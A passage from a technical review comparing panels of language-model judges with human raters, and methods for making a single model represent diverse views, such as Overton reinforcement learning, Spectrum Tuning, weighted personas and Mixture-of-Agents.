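The pattern was the same in all eight combinations of task and panel size. The removed judges ranked 1st to 6th in accuracy, and their replacements ranked 15th to 32nd. The panels' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and the number of human raters they were equivalent to rose by 11% to 33%. For these swaps, the researchers chose the most diverse panel among those more accurate than the original. When they chose panels directly for their match with the human distribution, the equivalent number of raters rose slightly more, by 15% to 34%.

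These gains may shrink on new items, because Li and colleagues used the same 1,000 items to choose each panel from thousands of candidates and to score it. An accuracy gain of 0.1 percentage points also amounts to only one item. Anyone building a panel would need human labels to find the right swaps. Requiring judges to come from different developers is a poor substitute, because panels of nine judges from nine developers were less than 3% more diverse than random panels of nine.

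### Judges that agree with one another but not with people

Developers often take agreement among model judges as a sign that their scores can be trusted. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on model answers to everyday, health and finance questions in eight Indian languages. Three people had rated each of 1,182 answers. The five model judges were DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B.

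The people and the models scored each answer on three criteria. Task quality was the checkable one, because it depended on whether the answer met the stated requirements. The researchers classed linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (invented content) as subjective. They then calculated the average correlation between the scores of two people, of two judges, and of one judge and one person:

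| | Linguistic acceptability | Hallucinations | Task quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.357 | 0.364 | 0.474 |
| Two judges | 0.356 | 0.349 | 0.530 |
| One judge and one person | 0.207 | 0.239 | 0.418 |
| Last correlation as a share of the first | 58% | 66% | 88% |

On the two subjective criteria, judges agreed with one another about as much as people did. If both groups had been responding to the same qualities, with this much individual variation, the correlation between a judge and a person would also have been about 0.36. It was much lower, so the judges must share some standard that people don't. A developer could not have discovered this from the judges' scores alone.

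Hallucination is an odd example of a subjective criterion, since whether an answer contains an invented claim is usually a question of fact. Some of the gap on hallucination may come from judges or raters who did not know the facts. The result also varied by language. The judges' correlation with one another exceeded their correlation with people by 0.227 in Bengali but only 0.005 in Telugu.

Mukherjee and colleagues also averaged the judges' scores and compared how well this average and a third person's scores each correlated with the average of two other people's scores. On linguistic acceptability, the correlation was about 0.25 for one judge and 0.38 for five, compared with 0.43 for the third person. On hallucinations, it rose from 0.29 to 0.41, compared with 0.44. They extrapolate that even an unlimited number of such judges would stay below the human level on both, by about 0.03 and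 0.01, but an extrapolation from five judges cannot establish whether such small differences are real. On task quality, the average of two judges did slightly better than the third person.

The combined scores of many model judges can thus track people's judgements nearly as well as one additional person's scores do. This compares many judges with only one person, but the result is more favourable to the models than the 58% and 66% figures.

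Neither comparison fully measures representativeness. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a judge that marked every answer one point too low could still correlate perfectly with people's scores. Three raters are also too few to show how opinions about an answer are distributed.

### Disagreement over the same texts

The evidence is more encouraging on whether models disagree about the same items as people do. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text concerns gun control or uses moral rhetoric. They gave the same written instructions to 13 models, 165 crowd workers and three coders. The coders were the researchers themselves, PhD students with a background in political science but no training in these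 tasks.

They measured disagreement among the models with $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that answer "yes". This is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the seven tasks on which the coders agreed more, the models' average disagreement was 0.075 for texts that the three coders labelled unanimously and 0.250 for texts on which the coders disagreed. In the other seven tasks, the figures were 0.085 and 0.239.

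The crowd workers labelled 20 texts from each task, the ten on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. On the same scale, the crowd's disagreement was 0.14 higher for the texts on which the models agreed least than for the others. Leaving out texts of medium difficulty probably exaggerates how closely the crowd's disagreement would match the models' on ordinary texts. In Kohli's data, where a third of the items were of medium difficulty, the rank correlation between the judges' disagreement and people's was only 0.30.

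Developers can therefore use disagreement within a panel to find the items on which they should ask people. This is useful for reliability and a first step towards representativeness, but it doesn't show that the panel splits in the same proportions as people do. If people split 80/20 on one text and 20/80 on another, a panel that split 50/50 on both would correctly mark both as contested but misreport opinion on each.

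Better instructions also removed some of the disagreement. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task, agreement among the coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the coders and most of the recent models rose too. By the rough test that separates noise from information, much of the original disagreement on that task was noise, which a system doesn't need to preserve.

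### Keeping more than each model's first choice

A majority vote uses only the answer each model ranks first. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) measured how much information this discards. They combined nine small models, each with at most three billion parameters, on 1,560 questions about mathematics, science, law and everyday situations. Each model answered each question once for the ordinary vote and eight more times to show how its answers were distributed.

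| Method | All questions | Right answer present but not the clear favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 63.0% | 6.2% |
| Average of the answer distributions | 71.4% | 37.2% |
| Average weighted by estimated reliability | 76.9% | 55.5% |
| Best single model | 75.0% | – |

When the researchers reduced each model's eight answers to the most common one before voting, accuracy was 63.1%, almost the same as for the ordinary vote. The second method's gain therefore did not come from asking each model more times.

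The weighted version estimates each model's reliability without an answer key. It starts with a guess at the reliabilities and uses them to work out how likely each answer is to be correct. It then raises its estimate for models that gave the likely answers, lowers it for the others, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. A model with estimated reliability $\pi$ gets the weight

$$w = \log\frac{\pi m}{1-\pi},$$

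where $m$ is the number of alternatives to the answer it gave. With four possible answers, a model that is right 80% of the time has a weight of about 2.5. One that is right 25% of the time, no better than chance, has a weight of zero, and one that does worse has a negative weight, so its support counts against an answer.

Weighting helped much more here than in Kohli's experiments, probably because these models differed more in quality. The plain vote scored 12 points below the best model, which suggests that several members were weak. The weighted panel beat the best single model by only 2.0 points, and that lead came mostly from mathematics questions.

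Every question had one correct answer, so Rozza and colleagues measured only reliability. On questions of opinion, keeping the distributions should also improve representativeness, because a view that is no model's first choice can still appear in the result. The reliability weights, however, could seriously harm representativeness. If a model represents a community whose members often disagree with everyone else, the method would rate it as unreliable and give its answers little weight, or even count them as evidence against the community's view.

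### Language inference and single labels

The most detailed of these comparisons, with 100 people per item, concern language inference. Whether "hoping for tips" follows from "playing a guitar on a street corner" depends mainly on how certain an inference has to be, and few people's answers would depend on their religion, income or politics. A panel could reproduce this kind of disagreement well and still fail to represent the views of people who want marijuana banned. Neither Kohli nor Li and colleagues name a population that the annotators represent or report results for separate groups.

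The models and the people may also have answered slightly different questions. Kohli asked the model judges to choose among "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction", and deliberately avoided plainer, crowdsourcing-style wording such as "definitely true".

The way the judges were asked also limited what either panel could achieve. Each judge gave one label, at a temperature of 0, so a judge that gave entailment a 60% probability and neutral 40% would answer "entailment". These single labels seem to have left out useful information. Some judges changed their answers when Li and colleagues listed the options in a different order. On MNLI and SNLI, at least 90% of the changes away from the most common human answer were to the second most common one.

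A judge that states percentages could report this information directly. If people split 60/30/10 and one model estimates 70/20/10, its squared error is 0.02, the same as the expected error from sampling 27 people at random on that item. Estimates this good may be uncommon on ChaosNLI. Kohli cites a 2023 study by Lee, An and Thorne in which single models failed to capture the spread of human answers there, but those models are several generations old. Neither Kohli nor Li and colleagues asked a current model for percentages on the same items, so their results don't show whether 32 judges giving one label each represent the annotators better than one judge that estimates the whole distribution.

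## Experiments in making one model more pluralistic

Feng and colleagues' argument for using several models depends partly on the premise that developers cannot easily make a single model more pluralistic. Researchers have since tried several ways to do this, mostly on small models. Some methods train the model further, while others leave its parameters unchanged and ask it for many answers, with or without personas.

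### Rewarding a response for the views it covers

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters to present a range of views without being asked to. They started from ValuePrism, a dataset of about 218,000 social situations with perspectives on each. To make a reference list of views for each situation, they removed duplicate perspectives and had a language model add new ones until there were at least five.

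The models first imitated about 16,000 example responses by Qwen3-14B, each with a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary. Reinforcement learning came next. The model wrote several responses to the same situation, a program scored them, and training made the responses that beat the group's average more likely. The score for a response was

$$S = w_C\, C + w_U\, U + F.$$

Here coverage, $C$, is the share of the reference views that the response includes. Uniqueness, $U$, is the share of the response's perspectives that are distinct from one another, and $F$ rewards correct formatting. Fu and colleagues set the weights $w_C$ and $w_U$ so that coverage could earn up to 1.5 points and uniqueness up to 0.3, while formatting could earn up to 0.2.

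The program used an embedding model that Fu and colleagues had fine-tuned to decide whether two sentences express the same view. It paired a sentence with a reference view only if each was the other's best match and they were similar enough, then removed both and repeated the search. This prevented several sentences from matching the same reference view. On marijuana, for example, "adults should choose for themselves" and "the state should stay out of private habits" might otherwise both match a view about personal liberty. The program also masked words from the question, because a shared word like "marijuana" makes sentences look more alike than they are. Without the one-to-one matching, the trained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on situations with five reference views fell from 54.6 to 39.4.

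The uniqueness term prevents a different kind of padding. Without it, responses kept getting longer during training. Adding it raised the share of distinct perspectives from 91.4% to 97.7% without reducing coverage. But when Fu and colleagues gave uniqueness as much weight as coverage, the coverage score fell to 43.7.

Neither term penalises views that nobody holds, so a response can earn full marks for coverage and uniqueness and still have a low validity.

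The table compares the trained models with the same models when explicitly prompted to give many views. The first test used held-out situations from the same dataset and measured how strongly the responses implied the reference views. The second used an adapted version of the benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

| System | Held-out situations: prompted | Held-out situations: trained | Other benchmark: prompted | Other benchmark: trained |
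|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.1 | 43.9 | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.2 | 45.6 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 | 47.2 | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | – | 0.441 | – |
| Modular Pluralism with Qwen3-14B | 39.2 | – | 0.389 | – |

On the held-out situations, all four trained models beat Modular Pluralism, the system of six community models and a summariser. Fu and colleagues had rebuilt that system with a newer main model. They emphasise the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's relative lead of 19.1%. On the other benchmark, Llama and Qwen3-8B still beat Modular Pluralism, but both Qwen2.5 models scored below it. Training also improved scores much less on that benchmark.

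The first test favours the trained models because their training data came from the same dataset as the test. They had learned to list the kinds of values it contains, in similar wording, whereas the community models had been trained on news and social media. The second test is therefore better evidence, and it still shows that a single model of 8 billion parameters can cover slightly more views than a system of seven models of similar or larger size.

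A larger problem is that a language model wrote the original reference views, and people only reviewed them. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset may be biased towards the values of majority groups. The training can teach a model to express more of the views on the list, but does not train it to express views that the list leaves out. Developers could replace the list with views collected from neglected communities, but Feng and colleagues doubt that companies will pay for this work.

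### Training on answers that differ

An alternative is to train a model on many people's actual answers, without choosing one as correct. For *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) assembled data from more than 40 sources, including opinion surveys, people's preferences between chatbot answers, and random draws from known distributions. A typical training sequence describes the task and then gives one person's answers to a series of questions, in random order. The model learns to predict the answers but not the questions.

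This training encourages two kinds of pluralism. For the first answer, the model has only the description, so it does best by matching the distribution of the population's answers. For later answers, it can also use the person's earlier answers, which is a form of steering. The researchers trained on each example only once because repeated passes could make the model overconfident.

They applied the method to Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, using about 39,000 sequences. The table gives averages across the three models. The first column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target distributions in seven datasets the models had not seen (lower is better). The second is the number of different valid answers among 100 attempts at tasks with many correct answers.

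| Version | Divergence from the target | Different valid answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.083 | 5.8 |
| Developer's post-trained model | 0.228 | 11.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning, starting from the base model | 0.069 | 36.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning, starting from the post-trained model | 0.069 | 33.4 |

The last row gives the most direct evidence on whether one model can be repaired. The training reduced the post-trained models' divergence by about 70%, to the same level as for models trained from the base version. A fairly small amount of further training therefore reversed whatever effect post-training had on the spread of their answers.

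On GlobalOpinionQA, the collection of international survey questions, the method improved on the base versions of Gemma (from 0.094 to 0.077) and Llama (from 0.108 to 0.091) but made no clear difference for Qwen. The developers' post-trained versions scored between 0.163 and 0.274. Base models were therefore already quite close, and much of what Spectrum Tuning adds is the ability to follow a description. Without examples in the prompt, the base models put only about half of their probability on valid answers, compared with more than 90% after Spectrum Tuning. (The divergence scores ignore probability on invalid answers.)

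Predicting individuals' answers remained hard. Given up to 21 of a person's earlier answers to the World Values Survey, the tuned models predicted the next answer correctly 42% to 44% of the time, at most about three percentage points better than the base models.

The tuned models also generally did worse than the developers' post-trained versions on standard tests of ability, and they often ignored requirements such as answering in five words. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the single best answer and matching a distribution may conflict so fundamentally that developers will need a separate model for each. Those two models would handle different kinds of task rather than serve different communities.

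Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, trained models to still give a single answer, but with a confidence that reflects how divided people are about it. The models classified texts by whether they were sarcastic, positive or offensive, explained each classification and gave a confidence between 0.5 and 1. If three of five annotators call a post offensive, the ideal output is "offensive" with a confidence of 0.6.

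The method first trains the model on examples, weighting them by how far the annotators agreed. A post on which all five agree counts three times as much as one that splits them 3–2 when the model is learning the label, but the split post counts five times as much as the unanimous one when it is learning the explanation. Reinforcement learning then rewards good explanations and confidence that matches the annotators' split. If the model labels a post "offensive" that three of the five annotators called offensive, it gets a confidence reward of 0.7 for a confidence of 0.9, and the full 1 for a confidence of 0.6.

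With only two labels, Lu and colleagues' measure of error is the same as total variation distance. The results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model are below. The first row follows from the average agreement in each dataset, because if a share $C$ of annotators chose the majority label, an even split is at distance $C - 0.5$ from the annotators' split.

| | Sarcasm | Positive or negative emotion | Offensiveness |
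|---|---|---|---|
| Always a 50/50 split | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Before training | 0.423 | 0.235 | 0.269 |
| Trained on majority labels | 0.216 | 0.246 | 0.196 |
| Also trained to give explanations and confidence | 0.158 | 0.156 | 0.173 |
| Full method | 0.146 | 0.147 | 0.160 |

Most of the improvement over majority labels came from adding explanations and confidence to ordinary training, and the more elaborate steps added little. The model did not get worse at predicting the majority label. Some of the remaining distance may be noise, since each item had only three to six annotators. If the public splits 60/40 on an item, even a model that predicts exactly that split will be about 0.17 away, on average, from the votes of five random people.

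The skill transferred poorly to other tasks. The model's distance on sarcasm was 0.265 after training on offensive posts, no better than always predicting a 50/50 split, and 0.301 after training on emotions. Developers may therefore need labels from several people for each new kind of judgement.

Even where it works, the method shows how many people disagree but not who they are. Its explanations of the disagreement are also limited, because the reference explanations are GPT-4o's guesses about why people differed, written after it saw how the annotators had voted. Lu and colleagues checked these guesses for plausibility, but nobody had recorded the annotators' own reasons.

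### Many personas and fitted weights

*Prompts to Proxies* leaves the model unchanged and looks for a set of personas whose combined answers match a survey. It builds each persona from attributes such as political ideology or attitude to risk. After each round, it checks which kinds of attribute produce the most varied answers and creates more personas with those kinds of attribute. It also finds the questions on which the personas agree most and invents attributes that might lead them to disagree. It generates the personas without using any human answers.

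The second stage gives each persona a weight. Suppose a share $r_{ik}$ of the public chose option $k$ on question $i$, and let $d_{j,ik}$ be 1 if persona $j$ chose that option and 0 if not. The system looks for weights $w_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i,k}\Big(r_{ik} - \sum_j w_j\, d_{j,ik}\Big)^2 + \alpha \sum_j |w_j|,$$

while keeping the predicted shares for each question close to a total of 1. The first term is the squared error, and the second pushes many weights to zero. On average, about 106 of the 300 personas kept a weight. The researchers fitted the weights on 85% of a survey's questions and tested them on the rest.

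They reported the most detailed comparison for a Pew survey about science, with Gemini 2.0 Flash playing every persona. The right-hand column is the square root of the mean squared error, which gives the typical size of a miss on an answer option:

| Method | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers as an "average adult" | 0.0918 | 30 points |
| Personas based on US census data, fitted weights | 0.0362 | 19 points |
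| *Prompts to Proxies* personas, equal weights | 0.0332 | 18 points |
| Personas from a simple request for variety, fitted weights | 0.0285 | 17 points |
| *Prompts to Proxies* personas, fitted weights | 0.0087–0.0110 | 9–10 points |

The range in the last row comes from two sets of runs. With equal weights, about 70% of the reduction from the first row to 0.0087 remains, so most of the gain over plain repeated sampling comes from varied personas. Weights cannot help when all 300 answers are the same, because they only change how much each answer counts.

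However, plain sampling is a weak baseline here, because telling the model to answer as an average adult is practically telling it to give the most common answer every time. None of the main comparisons included asking Gemini to state the percentages directly, which often works much better than sampling.

Fitting the weights also makes this a different task from zero-shot representation, in which a model gets only a question and the name of a population. *Prompts to Proxies* uses a population's answers to most of a survey to predict its answers to the rest. This can fill gaps in a survey, but developers can't use it to find out what an unsurveyed community thinks. Predictions also get worse when the topic changes. For the United States, the error was 0.015 when the researchers divided the questions at random, but 0.022 when they fitted the weights on questions about general attitudes, religion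 and ethics and tested them on political questions.

The personas need not resemble anyone in the population. Personas created for the United States, with only their weights refitted to Hong Kong's answers, had lower overall error than personas created for Hong Kong. The Hong Kong personas still had the lower error more often on the questions where the two populations differed most. Some weights must be negative, since the researchers had to reset negative predicted shares to zero. A persona with a negative weight lowers the predicted share of the answers it gives, so it can make the predicted percentages more accurate but can hardly represent a group of people.

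The same procedure could choose among personas played by different models. The researchers tried six models, one at a time, and the errors on the science survey ranged from 0.0087 to 0.0226, so the choice of model matters. A mixture might do better than the best single model, or the weaker models might add nothing.

### Several answers from one strong model

A fair test of a group of models compares it with one model that gives as many answers as the whole group. The best-known test of this kind concerns Mixture-of-Agents, in which several models draft answers and another writes a final answer from the drafts. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) described a "single-proposer" version, in which one model writes all the drafts. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that this version often outperforms the one with several models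 when its model is strong.

The first test used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4-based judge compares answers to everyday requests with reference answers by GPT-4. The best of six models won 53.1% of these comparisons alone. When one model wrote a final answer from six drafts, it won 59.1% if each draft came from a different model and 65.7% if all six came from the best model. Comparing only the mixture with the best model's single answer would have made the six-point gain appear to come from the variety of models.

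The result depends on the models being unequal. Across more than 70 combinations of models and temperatures, better drafts and more varied drafts were both associated with better final answers, but quality mattered more, so adding weak models for variety can make the answers worse. In another test, two models performed almost equally well alone on general-knowledge questions, scoring 66.4% and 66.2%. Final answers based on six drafts from the first model scored 71.3%, compared with 69.0% for six from the second and 70.7% for three from each. A developer who could not tell which model would produce the better set of drafts might reasonably have mixed them.

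Mixing also helped slightly on a test that combined general knowledge, code and mathematics, where each of three models was best at one subject. The best mixture scored 60.0%, compared with 59.7% for six drafts from the best model overall. Taking all six drafts from whichever model was best at each subject scored 62.7%. Li and colleagues count that as a single-model method, since all the drafts for a question come from one model. But it still requires choosing the model by subject, which is what a router does in multi-model collaboration.

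All these tests measure the quality of answers, not whether the answers represent people's views. If a model's answers always favour full legalisation of marijuana, all six drafts will favour it too, and a final summary cannot recover the missing views from them.

The same control still makes sense for pluralism, but the repeated answers must be able to differ. *VITAL* came close to this control when it replaced the six community models with one small model given six roles. The small model's comments covered nearly as many of the listed values as the community models' comments did.

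### Data, cost and control

The single-model methods differ from one another in cost and control as much as they differ from Modular Pluralism:

| Approach | Data it needs | What runs for each answer | How to add a community | Who shapes the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton reinforcement learning | Lists of views on thousands of situations | One small model | Add its views to the lists and retrain | Whoever compiles the lists |
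| Training on varied answers | Answers or labels from many individuals | One model | Collect its members' answers and retrain, or put examples in the prompt | Whoever chooses the respondents |
| Weighted personas | A population's answers to most of a survey | About 100 personas on one model | Survey it and refit the weights | Whoever chooses the survey and writes the personas |
| Repeated sampling | None beyond the model's own training | Several drafts and a final answer | Change the prompt | The model's developer and the prompt's author |
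| Modular Pluralism | Texts from each community | Six small models and a larger one | Train another small model | The operator and whoever builds the community models |

A trained single model is the cheapest to run, which matters for an assistant that answers millions of people. The main expense is collecting data and training, and it recurs whenever a community wants a change. Personas are cheaper to set up but more expensive to use. Creating 300 of them and having them answer a survey of about 100 questions cost roughly $0.80, but every persona that has a nonzero weight must then answer each new question. The method is therefore affordable for estimating public opinion but impractical for ordinary conversation.

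Weighted personas give people outside the developer some control that retraining does not. A researcher needs only public survey data and paid access to a model. A community could survey its own members and fit its own weights without the developer's permission, but it would still be choosing among personas that the developer's model generated and simulates, and the developer could change or withdraw that model. Spectrum Tuning gives a community more independence, but only if the developer has released the model's parameters.

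Modular Pluralism still makes it easiest to add or update one community's model at a time. But the control it could give communities remains largely theoretical, because researchers built all the community models in the experiments.

None of these experiments compares one model with several while holding both data and computation equal. The models Fu and colleagues trained were smaller than Modular Pluralism, but their training data was much closer to the first test. Li and colleagues held the number of drafts equal, but the models that wrote them differed in size and training data. *VITAL* used the same small model for the roles as for the community models, but without the communities' texts, and GPT-4o chose the roles.

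One small model could be trained on all the communities' texts, with a label for each community, so that it had the same data as the separate community models. To use the same amount of computation, the single model and the separate models would need the same total amount of training, and would have to write the same number of comments of the same length for the same summariser. Researchers could then compare the answers with survey results and ask members of each community whether the answers included their views. If the single model did as well, the remaining reasons to use separate models would be modularity and control.
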